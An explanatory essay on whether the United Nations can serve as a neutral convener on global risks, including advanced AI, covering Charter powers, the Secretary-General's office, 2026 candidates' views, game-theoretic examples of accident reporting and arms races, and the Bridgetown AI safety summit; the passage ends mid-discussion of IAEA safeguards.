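# The United Nations as a neutral forum on global risks, and whether it can be one without new bureaucracy

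## What the United Nations can convene and what it can compel

The United Nations (UN) was founded in 1945 to keep the peace and help its members cooperate on economic, social and humanitarian problems. Its 193 member states now share dangers that no government can remove alone, such as nuclear war, pandemics and failures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One proposal would make the UN the place where rival governments discuss these dangers. The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, would invite them, and the UN would claim no authority over the dangers and create no new agencies for them.

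Suppose two rival powers both run laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and an escape from either country would soon reach the other. Both would gain from an agreement to report accidents early. But a government that asks for talks may look as though it has something to confess, and neither wants the other to choose the venue, chair or agenda, so a third party has to call the meeting. The UN has several ways to do that, but far fewer ways to make the two delegations do anything once they meet.

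A forum is a place where states meet, exchange information and bargain, with no power to bind those who attend. Authority is the power to make decisions that states must obey, or to inspect and penalise them. A global risk is a danger that could severely harm many countries and that no state can remove alone. Risk reduction means measures that make a disaster or an unintended conflict less likely while the underlying rivalry continues, such as a hotline between two capitals, advance notice of a missile test, or a shared report on an accident. Convening power is the ability to bring parties to a meeting by invitation and standing, but not to order them there. *The Future of the UN Depends on a Secretary-General* (Marinescu, 2026) makes the same distinction about secretaries-general: "They can convene, facilitate, urge, appeal, and exhort. They cannot compel."

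### The Assembly recommends, the Council can bind

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, sets up six principal organs, two of which matter most here. In the General Assembly, every member state has one vote. Under Article 10, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations on it to members or to the Security Council. Article 11 extends this to the principles of disarmament, Article 13 to studies that promote cooperation in fields such as health, and Article 14 to the peaceful adjustment of any situation likely to harm friendly relations among nations. These powers are broad enough to cover every global risk in the proposal. The Assembly is also a forum in the sense just given. The UN's *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* describes it as "a unique forum for multilateral discussion".

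*Chapter IV* of the United Nations Charter limits the General Assembly's powers over peace and security. If a question in this area calls for action, the Assembly must refer it to the Security Council. While the Council is dealing with a dispute, Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on it unless the Council asks. The Assembly does have authority over money. It approves the budget and divides the expenses among the members (Article 17), and a state that falls two full years behind loses its vote unless the Assembly excuses it (Article 19). It may also create subsidiary organs (Article 22). The Assembly could therefore found a forum on global risks and require every member to help pay for it, but it could not oblige them to attend or to follow the forum's conclusions.

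Recommendations can still lead to action. Global Observatory's *On UN Good Offices, the Less the Council Agrees* (2026) describes how the Assembly took up the Suez crisis of 1956 in an emergency session. Britain and France were at war with Egypt and, as permanent members of the Security Council, had left it unable to act. The Assembly's resolutions gave the Secretary-General the basis for reopening the blocked canal, and Britain and France could not block the mandate. He appointed a retired American general, Raymond Wheeler, who hired a salvage fleet and finished the clearance in April 1957. The UN could clear wrecks with hired ships, but an agreement to disclose laboratory accidents or weapons tests depends on what the rivals themselves do afterwards.

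The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions, which they do not promise for any other political organ of the UN. But much of what the Council does is advice. Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, lets it investigate a dispute, call on the parties to settle it, and recommend terms.

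The Security Council can compel states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may call on the parties to comply with provisional measures while it considers the matter (Article 40). It may then decide on measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations (Article 41), and if it judges these inadequate, it may use armed force (Article 42). The Council has no army of its own. Under Article 43, states are to supply forces through special agreements, which each contributing state must ratify.

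Article 39 does not define a threat to the peace or limit it to the movement of armies. On the text alone, the Security Council could treat an epidemic or a dangerous technology as such a threat and order states to act. The obstacle is the voting rule in Article 27, in *Chapter V* of the United Nations Charter. A decision on substance needs nine votes out of fifteen, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. Any one of the five can therefore veto a draft by voting against it, however many other members support it.

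An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto, even though the Charter calls for the permanent members' "concurring votes". The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's practice, gives the extreme case of resolution 2504 (2020), which passed with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. A party to a dispute must also abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, but not under Chapter VII. A permanent member therefore cannot veto Chapter VI recommendations about its own dispute, but it can veto sanctions against itself. The United States, China and Russia, whose rivalry matters most for nuclear war and advanced AI, all have this protection, so the Council can compel almost any state except those whose cooperation on these two dangers is most needed.

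Unlike substantive decisions, the Security Council's procedural decisions cannot be vetoed. They need nine votes from any members, so the Council can take up a subject over a permanent member's objection. Even the Council, the UN organ with the most authority, can therefore convene a discussion much more easily than it can compel action.

### The office of Secretary-General

*Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter sets out the Secretary-General's legal position in five short articles. The Secretary-General is the organisation's "chief administrative officer" (Article 97), performs whatever functions the main political organs entrust to the office (Article 98) and appoints the staff (Article 101). Richard Gowan, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, calls the job description "pretty thin" in *The Seven Parts the UN Secretary General Must Play*. The General Assembly appoints the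 Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the veto applies. Ten straw polls had produced no successor to António Guterres by early December 2026, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*.

Article 100 bars the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government, and each member state agrees not to try to influence them. This is the most important provision in the chapter for a neutral host, because it gives rival states a legal reason to expect that the Secretary-General works for neither of them. Marinescu doubts that it settles the matter, because a Secretary-General who offends a permanent member risks losing a second term. Boutros Boutros-Ghali lost his after clashing with Washington over Bosnia, according to Global Observatory. Article 100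 offers much less protection against this pressure than against direct instructions.

The Charter gives the Secretary-General only one political power outright. Under Article 99, he or she may bring to the Council's attention any matter that "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security. Sievers and Daws (2026) point out in *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99* that Rule 3 of the Council's own rules says its president "shall call a meeting" if the Secretary-General does so. This is the closest the Secretary-General comes to giving an order, and it applies to the Council's president. Article 99 does not allow a Secretary-General to summon two rival governments to talks with each other, or even to call a special session of the Assembly, which under Article 20 requires a request from the Council or a majority of members.

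Sievers and Daws report that counts of how often Secretaries-General have used Article 99 range from four to more than a hundred, because few of them cited it openly. Citing it entitles a Secretary-General to a Council meeting but gives them no control over the result. In 1976 Kurt Waldheim wrote to the Council's president about the civil war in Lebanon without citing the article. The *New York Times* suggested at the time that he left it out because a formal invocation would have obliged the Council to hold a meeting that Arab governments did not want. The Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of that year. In December 2023 Guterres cited the article over the war in Gaza, and the Council met two days later with his letter on its agenda. Thirteen members voted for a draft resolution demanding a humanitarian ceasefire, the United Kingdom abstained, and the United States vetoed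 it.

The wording of Article 99 would cover a pandemic or an AI failure if the Secretary-General thought it a threat to international peace. In practice its use has been narrower. Sievers and Daws give what they call a generous list of cases, from Korea in 1950 to Gaza, and every one concerns a war, a coup, a hostage crisis or similar violence. They add that the publicity from invoking the article may give diplomacy momentum but may also hinder quiet talks. The publicity is a drawback for governments that would admit to an accident only in private.

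### Good offices

Most of what a Secretary-General does between rivals is known as good offices, the use of the Secretary-General's personal standing to carry messages, propose terms or mediate. The United Nations describes them as public and private steps that draw on the office-holder's "independence, impartiality and integrity" to keep disputes from arising, escalating or spreading. They range from a telephone call to a full mediation, and they depend on the parties' consent, as United Nations University, the organisation's research and teaching arm, notes.

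The phrase "good offices" does not appear in the Charter. Successive Secretaries-General built up the practice, and Marinescu concludes that it rests on political tolerance, not legal right. The United Nations, however, traces the role to Articles 98 and 99 as well as to practice. Each account is partly right. Article 98 clearly covers mediation that the Council or the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to undertake. When the parties make the request, or the Secretary-General acts unprompted, the legal basis is weaker and the role depends mostly on the parties' consent. The Council has encouraged the Secretary-General to continue using good offices, in resolution 2788, which Global Observatory notes it adopted unanimously in July 2025.

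Good offices need no mandate, so they can begin before the Council has agreed on anything. On 23 September 1980, the day after Iraq invaded Iran, Waldheim told the Council that he had already appealed to both governments and offered his help. The Council then passed a resolution supporting his efforts, and in November he appointed Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, as his representative, whom both sides accepted. Global Observatory treats the episode as proof that a Secretary-General can move first, and it is good evidence for that narrow point, though the war went on until 1988.

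Kofi Annan, Secretary-General from 1997 to 2006, described a drawback of this method from experience. According to Annan (2006), a mediator must stay on good terms with all parties, which often means complete discretion, even under pressure to take a stand. But the public also expects a Secretary-General to speak for universal values, and in that role impartiality cannot mean neutrality. Because the same person holds both jobs, a Secretary-General hosting talks between rivals would have to decide how often to speak publicly about what one of them has done.

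### Which UN

People who say "the UN" should do something, or has failed to, may mean different bodies. The Secretariat is the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, with headquarters in New York and offices in Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi. It carries out what the UN's organs decide. If the Secretary-General invites governments to a meeting, its staff book the room and write the papers.

Funds and programmes, such as the children's fund UNICEF and the UN Development Programme, are subsidiary bodies of the General Assembly, as Monmouth University Library's *United Nations Research Guide* explains. Each has its own leadership and budget and relies on voluntary contributions, which donors can stop. The United Nations describes its specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, as independent international organisations. Governments set up each agency by a separate agreement,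 and a further agreement links it to the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. The Secretary-General chairs a board where the heads of all these bodies meet twice a year, but has no general power to give orders to an independent agency.

These distinctions affect what "no new bureaucracy" would mean. A Secretary-General can use existing staff to hold a round of talks. A new programme needs an Assembly vote and then donors. A new specialised agency needs a treaty among the states that want it. The distinctions also matter when assigning blame. The World Health Organization has its own member states and rules, so a complaint about its conduct in a pandemic is weak evidence about how well the Secretary-General could host a meeting.

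### Four positions

The proposal for a UN forum has three main rivals, which makes four positions in all:

- The UN should host talks on global risks, with the Secretary-General as convener, and should neither govern those risks nor found agencies for them.
- States should give the UN more authority over global risks, so that it can make binding rules or inspect and penalise.
- The UN should confine itself to war and peace and leave other global risks alone.
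- States should hold their talks on global risks outside the UN, directly between the powers concerned or in smaller groups.

Governments seldom hold any of these views in pure form. TRT World's *UNSC members urge reform, accountability as Guterres' term nears end* (2025) summarises a December 2025 Security Council debate on what members wanted from the next Secretary-General. The United Kingdom praised the UN's unique ability to convene states and asked for wider use of good offices, but it also wanted the UN to refocus on core priorities, including development aid and human rights. France wanted a return to basics. The United States complained of a bloated bureaucracy, and Russia asked the Secretary-General for "neutrality and equidistance".

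The four positions differ on four questions. The first is whether the UN is neutral ground, which depends on its venue, chair, agenda, information and staff. The second is how much a Secretary-General can achieve by convening governments that he or she cannot command. The third is whether standing talks between rivals lower the risk of disaster at all. The fourth is whether a forum could stay small inside an organisation that Guterres has been trying to slim down since March 2025 through the UN80 reform programme.

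## The case for a UN that hosts talks on global risks and does not govern them

Defenders of a UN forum on global risks start from the modest premise that rival governments need to know what each other are doing and need somewhere to ask.

The full proposal is for a forum that the Secretary-General convenes, with no authority and no new agency. No prominent official, scholar or candidate for Secretary-General seems to have defended all of it. Several have defended large parts, usually while also supporting something it rules out.

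### Who holds which part

Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, a candidate for Secretary-General who is on leave as head of the UN's trade and development body, comes closest to this position. In *A New Vision for the United Nations* (2026), she writes that the UN's role is "to help craft solutions, not to dictate them". She wants governments to see the UN again as a trusted convener, calls it the only forum where all states meet as sovereign equals, and asks it to provide a space for dialogue about cyberattacks. She writes that the UN "does not need to do everything" and credits a small team with the 2022 agreements that reopened the Black Sea to grain exports. But she also says that good offices are not enough. She wants better-funded mediators and a new plan for peace operations, and she defends the Security Council's power to make binding decisions. She led the Council's tenth straw poll with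 eleven favourable votes out of fifteen, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), but two permanent members opposed her.

Rafael Grossi, the Argentine head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the clearest reasons for not governing AI from above. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. At the United Nations' *UN Town Hall*, a televised debate among six candidates in July 2026, a moderator asked whether he would back a verification system for autonomous weapons. Grossi replied that a nuclear-style system "would be an illusion". He said the IAEA tracks tangible material, whereas AI development is diffuse and spans many jurisdictions. He proposed a "collaborative platform" on which governments and developers would work out some rules of behaviour together.

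Other parts of Grossi's programme fit the forum position less well. In *Renewing the Promise*, Grossi (2025) promises to engage with all sides and cut overlapping mandates, but he wants the UN to be active in conflicts, not merely available. *How Rafael Grossi Would Lead the United Nations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, summarises an interview in which he said that a Secretary-General has "authority" but not "power". By "authority" he seems to mean personal standing, not a right to give orders. His doubts about verification are also limited to AI, and he does not suggest that nuclear material needs less inspection.

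Most of the other candidates in the July debate wanted a convener too, but several also wanted rules. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, said that the Secretary-General "has to be a convener", and in the same answer asked for clear rules that governments and companies would have to follow. She has since withdrawn, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, stressed the Secretary-General's neutrality but hoped that the 193 members would agree on a framework for governing AI. María Fernanda Espinosa, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, offered herself as an "honest broker". PassBlue's *The Latest Candidate to Lead the UN Suggests Creating Crisis Prevention Hubs* (2026) reports that she has also proposed new crisis-prevention hubs, the kind of addition that the forum position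 excludes.

Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, a late entrant, took no part in that debate. Al-Oraibi's *The UN is a convening table where every member has a voice*, an interview with Nusseibeh when she was her country's UN envoy, has the forum idea in its title. In it she also welcomed American pressure for a more efficient organisation.

Analysts are divided in much the same way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The United Nations at Eighty* (2025) collects essays from think tanks in fifteen countries. In it, Michele Valensise of Italy's Institute of International Affairs wants the UN to remain a "forum for mediation and consensus-building". Chen Dongxiao of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies wants a Secretary-General who can mediate between big powers and merge overlapping offices, though he warns that "neutrality cannot mean passivity". In *Can the Next Secretary-General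 Bring the UN Back to Relevance?*, Nossel (2026) asks for a forum where leaders feel compelled to appear in person, but she also wants the UN to be a place for action as well as talk.

Adam Day of United Nations University is closer to the full position on new structures. In *To Stay Relevant in 2026, the U.N. Must Look Outward*, Day (2026) urges UN leaders to spend less effort on internal reform and more on bringing the permanent five into regular contact, to keep their confrontations from escalating. The leaders would do this within the organization "as it is currently constituted".

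*In Defense of Multilateralism* (Barrett, Guéhenno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "first UN", where member states meet and negotiate, from the "second UN", the departments, funds and programmes that work for them. In these terms, supporters of the forum position want more of the first UN and no growth in the second. Barrett and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They would make some voluntary reporting by states mandatory, create ways to hold states accountable for environmental results, and add a council on economic cooperation.

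The promise to create no new bodies has the fewest defenders. Grossi and Grynspan both want to remove duplication, but neither's vision statement rules out new bodies. Guterres came close to the idea with his proposed Emergency Platform, which he intended as a procedure for convening governments and agencies in a global shock, not as a permanent body.

### Dangers that come from misreading

The argument for the forum begins with dangers that rivals both want to avoid, whether or not they trust each other. Part of the danger comes from each side misreading the other. In January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase. The alarm ended within minutes. The episode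 supports the case for exchanging notices, but it also shows that a notice between diplomats is useless if it does not reach the radar crews.

A simple calculation shows how much one report can change. The incident and all its numbers are invented. Part of country A's power grid fails, and engineers trace the failure to software from country B, a rival. Either an AI system in B went out of control by accident or B attacked. A's government puts the probability of an attack at 0.4. If it retaliates after an accident, it starts a needless conflict, at a cost of 50. If it waits after an attack, it leaves itself open to another, at a cost of 100. The right choice in either case costs nothing. The expected costs are:

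- Retaliating: 0.6 × 50 = 30
- Waiting: 0.4 × 100 = 40

A therefore retaliates, even though it thinks an accident is more likely. If *p* is the probability of an attack, the two choices have the same expected loss when 100*p* = 50(1 − *p*), or *p* = 1/3. A does better to retaliate when *p* is higher than that.

Now suppose that both governments let an outside reporter examine the evidence, and that the reporter says "accident" in 90% of accidents and 15% of attacks. The probability that an accident occurs and the reporter calls it one is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The probability that an attack occurs and the reporter calls it an accident is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. So A hears "accident" 60% of the time, and when it does, the probability of an attack is 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.1. Waiting now has an expected loss of 10 and retaliating has an expected loss of 45, so A waits.

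If the reporter says "attack", the probability of an attack rises to 0.85 and A retaliates, at an expected loss of 7.5. Averaged over both possible reports, A's expected loss is 9, compared with 30 without one. A gains from the report even if it cares nothing for B, so a hostile government might still want one. B also gains when it is innocent, because A retaliates every time without the report. The report cuts the share of these incidents that end in retaliation for an accident from 60% to 6%.

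The result depends on what the reporter can see. A reporter who only repeats B's own account will say "accident" every time, because B will say so whether or not it attacked. A's estimate then stays at 0.4 and A retaliates. If the reporter still recognises 90% of accidents, the word "accident" changes A's decision only if the reporter uses it in fewer than 67.5% of attacks. That standard is lenient, but a forum with no right to inspect can meet it only if B opens its records voluntarily or other governments supply their own evidence. A mediator who wants peace above all may also be tempted to say "accident" whatever the evidence.

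Suspicion also limits what a report can do. If A begins with a probability of attack above 0.75, even a report of "accident" from the good reporter leaves that probability above one third, and A retaliates. A report that would calm two less suspicious governments may therefore do little for two with a long record of hostility.

Most importantly, the report works only where the problem is ignorance. If B did attack, accurate information gives A better grounds for retaliating. And if A has been looking for an excuse to weaken B, it may lose only 5 instead of 50 from a mistaken retaliation. The threshold for retaliating then falls to about 0.05, so A retaliates even though the report has lowered the probability of an attack to 0.1. A forum does not end a territorial dispute or a race for military advantage by giving each side more information about it.

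### What a standing meeting place adds

The case for a permanent meeting place comes from theories about why governments build international institutions. The best-known statement is Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). Keohane, an American political scientist, asked how states could cooperate without a dominant power to make them. He drew on the economist Ronald Coase, whose work implied that parties can bargain to an efficient result if their legal rights are clear, information is perfect and bargaining takes no money or effort. World politics meets none of these conditions, and Keohane argued that states create shared rules and regular procedures, which he called regimes, largely to compensate.

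Bargaining has what economists call transaction costs. The parties must find each other, agree on a place and an agenda, negotiate, and then check what the others do. Many of these costs are fixed, and governments incur them again each time they start from nothing. Suppose setting up a meeting takes *F* in time and political effort and discussing one issue takes *c*. Then *n* separate negotiations take *n*(*F* + *c*), while one standing arrangement takes *F* + *nc*, a saving of (*n* − 1)*F*. The UN already has conference rooms, interpreters and a delegation from almost every government, so most of the work in *F* is already done. This is the economic reason for using the UN instead of building something new. But a standing arrangement also has running costs, which continue in years when nobody has much to discuss.

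Keohane also argues that regular meetings can make a government's word more credible without any penalty beyond the loss of its reputation. A government that misleads its counterparts at a single meeting may never see them again, but at a standing forum it must face the same delegations the next month. If it has lied about an accident, they will doubt its statements about other subjects. Some of the work of setting up talks is also hard to do in a crisis. After a blackout like the one in the example, the governments would have only hours to find a channel that they might otherwise spend months negotiating.

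But Keohane's evidence came mainly from trade, money and oil among the advanced market economies, most of which were allies. He said explicitly that regimes help governments whose interests already overlap. His theory gives good reason to expect a standing forum to help rivals avoid accidents that neither wants, but much less reason to expect it to restrain a military competition that each hopes to win.

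Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, identify centralisation and independence as the two properties that a formal organisation has and a set of rules lacks. Centralisation means a stable structure with staff who support the states' common activities. Independence means the organisation can act with some autonomy from its members within a limited field. In a forum, centralisation is the fixed venue, the records and the people who circulate documents, while independence allows a chair or a technical reporter to put forward a finding that neither rival has written. The reporter in the grid example needs this independence because A would ignore an official of B, and B would keep an official of A away from the evidence.

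Abbott and Snidal only partly support limiting the UN to a forum. They give centralisation and independence as reasons for having organisations with staff, and they say such organisations can help states enforce commitments. A forum with no staff would be neither centralised nor independent, so it would have to borrow existing officials to keep the records and prepare the technical papers.

### What Lindley's cases found

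Theory does not settle whether information from a third party calms real conflicts. In *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007), the political scientist Dan Lindley looked at the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers met to manage crises after Napoleon's defeat, and at four UN peacekeeping missions, in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia.

Of these cases, the Concert most resembles a forum. In a separate article, *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, Lindley calls it the first peacetime forum in which several powers managed crises together. Before it, the powers had dealt with crises in pairs and had never all met to manage one. He writes that the chief benefit of meeting together was that they could exchange information faster, which agrees with Keohane's account of why meetings are worthwhile.

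The peacekeeping cases gave mixed results. Lindley found it "surprisingly hard" for UN monitors in buffer zones to increase what the two sides knew about each other. Missions helping to build new political institutions did better, using information to refute harmful rumours and support democracy. Lindley concluded that transparency "falls short of being an elixir of peace", according to the Kroc Institute's *Political scientist writes new book on information as a tool for peace*.

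The difference is probably due to how much the parties already knew. Armies that face each other across a narrow strip of land watch each other constantly, so a UN patrol can add little. Voters in Cambodia, preparing for an election after years of civil war, had few sources they could believe. If this explanation is right, a UN forum would add least where rivals already have good intelligence, as the nuclear powers do about each other's missile silos, which they can count from space. They could learn more from a forum about events that satellites cannot detect, such as a laboratory accident or an AI developer losing control of a system, provided that somebody who knows is willing to speak.

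Lindley's cases leave a large gap in the argument, though. Four of the five concern UN staff in the field, who often had permission to patrol or run broadcasts, powers a forum would not have. The only forum among the cases predates the UN by more than a century, and its members were a few great powers.

### Why governments might attend

The forum's defenders argue that the UN should have no power to demand information, however valuable, because that power would drive away the governments whose information matters most. A state that expects a meeting to end in an obligation will send lawyers or stay away. If it knows that nothing said there can bind it, it risks only the time spent attending.

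Research on informal cooperation gives this some support. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, studied groups of states that meet regularly without a treaty or a large permanent staff. They describe these groups as a "low risk forum" for finding common solutions, which states can then carry out themselves or hand to a formal body. They argue that states choose such groups over formal organisations when they need flexibility, speed, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that precise, binding rules applied by an outside body have clear advantages, but that governments often prefer looser agreements because they are easier to reach and take away less sovereignty. A government that rejects global governance of AI, as the United States does, could still send engineers to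 compare accident reports.

Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, built a dataset of formal and informal bodies and argued that states often choose informal ones for less admirable reasons. Informal bodies let officials in powerful states keep control of their own international dealings and help politicians get around opponents at home. On this account, a government's attendance is weak evidence that it intends to disclose anything. The informality that persuades it to attend also lets it stay silent, or report an accident only after others have found out.

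Defenders of a forum accept that it may obtain only partial disclosure from states. They compare it with what the UN could realistically obtain, given the permanent members' veto. If the alternative is a strong rule that exempts the most dangerous states, partial disclosure from those states may be worth more. The case for a forum is weaker if binding rules are achievable, or if years of inconsequential talks use up the political will to write them.

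The research on informal bodies also does not establish where the talks should take place. The groups that Vabulas and Snidal study usually meet outside the UN, and two rivals can hold non-binding talks at any venue.

### A seat for every state

The UN's advantage over the hotel as a venue for talks is its universal membership. A pandemic or a failure of a widely used AI system can do its worst damage in countries that had no part in causing it. Those countries may also have information that others need. The first cases of a new disease may appear in a state with no advanced laboratories, and its health ministry may know of them before any great power does. If that state has no place in the talks, it has less reason to report promptly.

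Several think-tank contributors to the Council on Foreign Relations collection value the UN for giving smaller or weaker states a voice. Heena Makhija of India's Observer Research Foundation writes that the General Assembly offers a platform for setting norms on AI, especially to smaller states. Eghosa Osaghae of the Nigerian Institute of International Affairs says that the UN has given weaker states protection and a voice in an order that superpowers dominate. Both want more than a forum, since Makhija asks for norms and Osaghae for "rules-based global governance". But their reason for valuing the UN applies equally to a body that only hosts talks.

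Universal membership makes quick and frank exchange harder. Two rival governments are more likely to admit an accident to each other than to the 191 other members, some of which are allied with one of them. The most plausible answer is to include every state in the forum but not in every meeting. The Secretary-General could host private talks between the rivals and give the Assembly an account that both had approved. Smaller states would then know that the talks had taken place and learn some of what was said, though the rivals would decide how much.

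## The case for giving the UN more authority

Supporters of a stronger UN object that a forum lets each government decide how much danger to create and how much to disclose about it. Some global risks persist because governments benefit from the programmes that create them, and those governments may keep the programmes however clearly their rivals explain the danger. Supporters therefore argue that talks need to be backed by binding rules, with inspectors to check compliance and penalties for states that cheat.

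### A race that talk does not slow

Suppose two states, A and B, are each deciding whether to race to build a powerful and dangerous AI system or to hold back. The invented numbers below show how much each government values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state that races alone gains a lead worth 4 and leaves its rival with 1. If both race, neither gains a lead and both face more danger, so each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced.

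Racing is better for A whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the UN hosts talks, the two governments can explain their fears, agree that mutual restraint would be better and promise to practise it. None of this changes the numbers in the table, so racing is still better by 1. More information does not help either, because if A became certain that B would keep its promise, A could race and collect 4. A reliable report could ease the ignorance that caused the problem in the power-grid example, but the race is a problem of incentives and persists even when both governments know everything.

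Two rival states could both gain from an authority with power over them. Suppose it inspects both and penalises any that race. The expected penalty, *e*, is the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. A racer now gets 4 − *e* against a restrained rival and 2 − *e* against another racer, so restraint is better in both cases when *e* is greater than 1. The penalty must therefore be above 2 if inspectors detect half of all racing, and above 10 if they detect a tenth. Once it is large enough, both states restrain themselves, neither is penalised, and each gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get if both raced without a penalty.

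Inspectors can also wrongly accuse states that show restraint. If they penalise 50% of states that race but also 10% of those that show restraint, only the difference of 40 percentage points discourages racing, so the penalty must exceed 2.5 instead of 2 to deter it.

The argument is weaker if the race continues for many years, because each state can then punish the other by racing in return. Suppose both restrain themselves until one discovers that the other is racing, after which both race permanently. A state that cheats gains 1 a year until its rival finds out and loses 1 a year afterwards. If it values each year at 80% of the year before, cheating does not pay if the rival finds out after three years, but it does pay if the rival takes four. Inspections that exposed cheating within three years could therefore deter it without a UN penalty. They would not deter it if a short lead were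 enough to win the race permanently.

The governments may also have misjudged what racing is worth. If a state racing alone runs such a high risk of disaster that its lead is really worth 2.5, each state does best by holding back as long as the other does. A forum could help by convincing both governments of the danger and reassuring each about the other. The choice between a forum and an authority therefore depends partly on how much a state would gain by racing alone, which is disputed.

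### The Toda papers

Jordan Ryan argued for binding rules on AI in two papers for the Toda Peace Institute, a research institute in Tokyo. In *The Secretary-General This Moment Demands*, Ryan (2026) calls AI a "governance emergency" and wants the next Secretary-General to press states to move "from advisory recommendations to binding norms". He expects powerful actors to resist, and attributes much of the resistance to those with the greatest commercial and strategic interest in avoiding regulation. He writes that the Secretary-General should argue publicly that the absence of governance is itself a risk to international peace and security. He asks for fuller use of the office's existing powers rather than a stronger office. This includes regular use of Article 99 when major powers act outside agreed frameworks and the Security Council cannot respond.

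*From Reform to Reinvention* (Ryan, 2026), published earlier the same month, proposes a UN Digital Council with members from governments, companies and civil society. The council would have a permanent technical secretariat and "binding advisory authority", a phrase that is hard to interpret because advice that states may ignore does not bind them. It would begin with norms on autonomous weapons, the transparency of algorithms in public decisions, and state surveillance. Ryan's later paper, however, advises consolidating existing bodies.

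Neither paper sets out who would inspect AI laboratories or what a state would lose by breaking a norm. In the race, a norm without inspectors or penalties deters cheating only through damage to a cheat's reputation, if the cheating is discovered. To stop the race, that damage would have to exceed 1 on average, counting the times cheating goes undiscovered. Ryan's programme would require more of states than a forum does, but it leaves out the inspection and penalties on which the argument for authority depends.

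Ryan also accepts that states will not abolish the veto in the near term. Article 108 of the Charter lets any permanent member block an amendment. He wants the permanent five to promise not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and more than 120 states have endorsed a code of conduct to that effect. Ryan calls voluntary restraint "operationally insufficient", because veto use in recent years has been among the heaviest in decades. Even if all five kept the promise, it would cover only genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, so a permanent member could still veto an order to open its AI laboratories.

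### The Bridgetown proposal

Guterres proposed a more cautious plan on 23 November 2026 at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. He asked states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, safety standards, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

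The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reports that Guterres warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards. This is the incentive problem in the example above, but his framework would do little to change those incentives. Amandeep Singh Gill, his envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said of it before the summit that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes him describing it as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety systems. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda.

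How much authority the framework would need depends mainly on what "oversight" means, which Guterres's reported remarks do not specify. A forum could have experts test voluntarily submitted models and publish the results, but it would need authority for them to enter a laboratory uninvited or stop a model's release.

Two other leaders at the summit came closer to proposing penalties. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also said that the right to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of buying it. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wanted market access to depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed, according to allAfrica. A developer that lost enough customers might find racing unprofitable,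 and no state could prevent that loss with a Security Council veto. But Barbados is a small market, and the threat would work only if large economies joined in.

### The nuclear precedent

Grossi's agency, the IAEA, is the main precedent for international inspection of a dangerous technology. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the General Assembly in December 1953, and governments established it in 1957. At first, its inspectors checked only the plants and materials that a member state had agreed to put under the agency's safeguards, often because a foreign supplier insisted.

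The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, went much further. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state declares what it has, and inspectors audit its records, measure and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. But the inspectors' routine work concentrated on what states had declared.

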